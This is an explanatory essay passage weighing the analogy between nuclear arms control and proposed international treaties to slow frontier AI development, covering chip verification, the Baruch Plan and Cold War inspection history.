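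Frontier AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. Chips don't give off radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect than nuclear material. Anyone who steals or downloads a trained model can copy it, while someone who steals a bomb has only that one. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Hiroshima also convinced nearly everyone that the danger was real, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that states developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for military advantage, and could partly separate them from related civilian industries. With frontier AI, an army may want the same model that a company sells to accountants.

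Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful despite these differences. It provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed plans, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history. But if the comparison is useful however much the two technologies differ, it cannot show whether a particular AI treaty would work. Several of the scholars Hatz reviewed concede that there has been only one nuclear age, so no one can observe what else might have happened.

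Two warnings from nuclear history apply quite directly to frontier AI. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it seemed designed to preserve an American lead, and China could make the same objection to an AI slowdown that came with tighter controls on its chips. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap missile launchers, both put more warheads on each missile. AI developers limited to a fixed number of chips would try just as hard to get more from each one.

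CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War treaties. Baker is more hopeful and thinks verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, but only if negotiators concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods before they need them. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about inspections for more than 40 years before agreeing to them in 1987.
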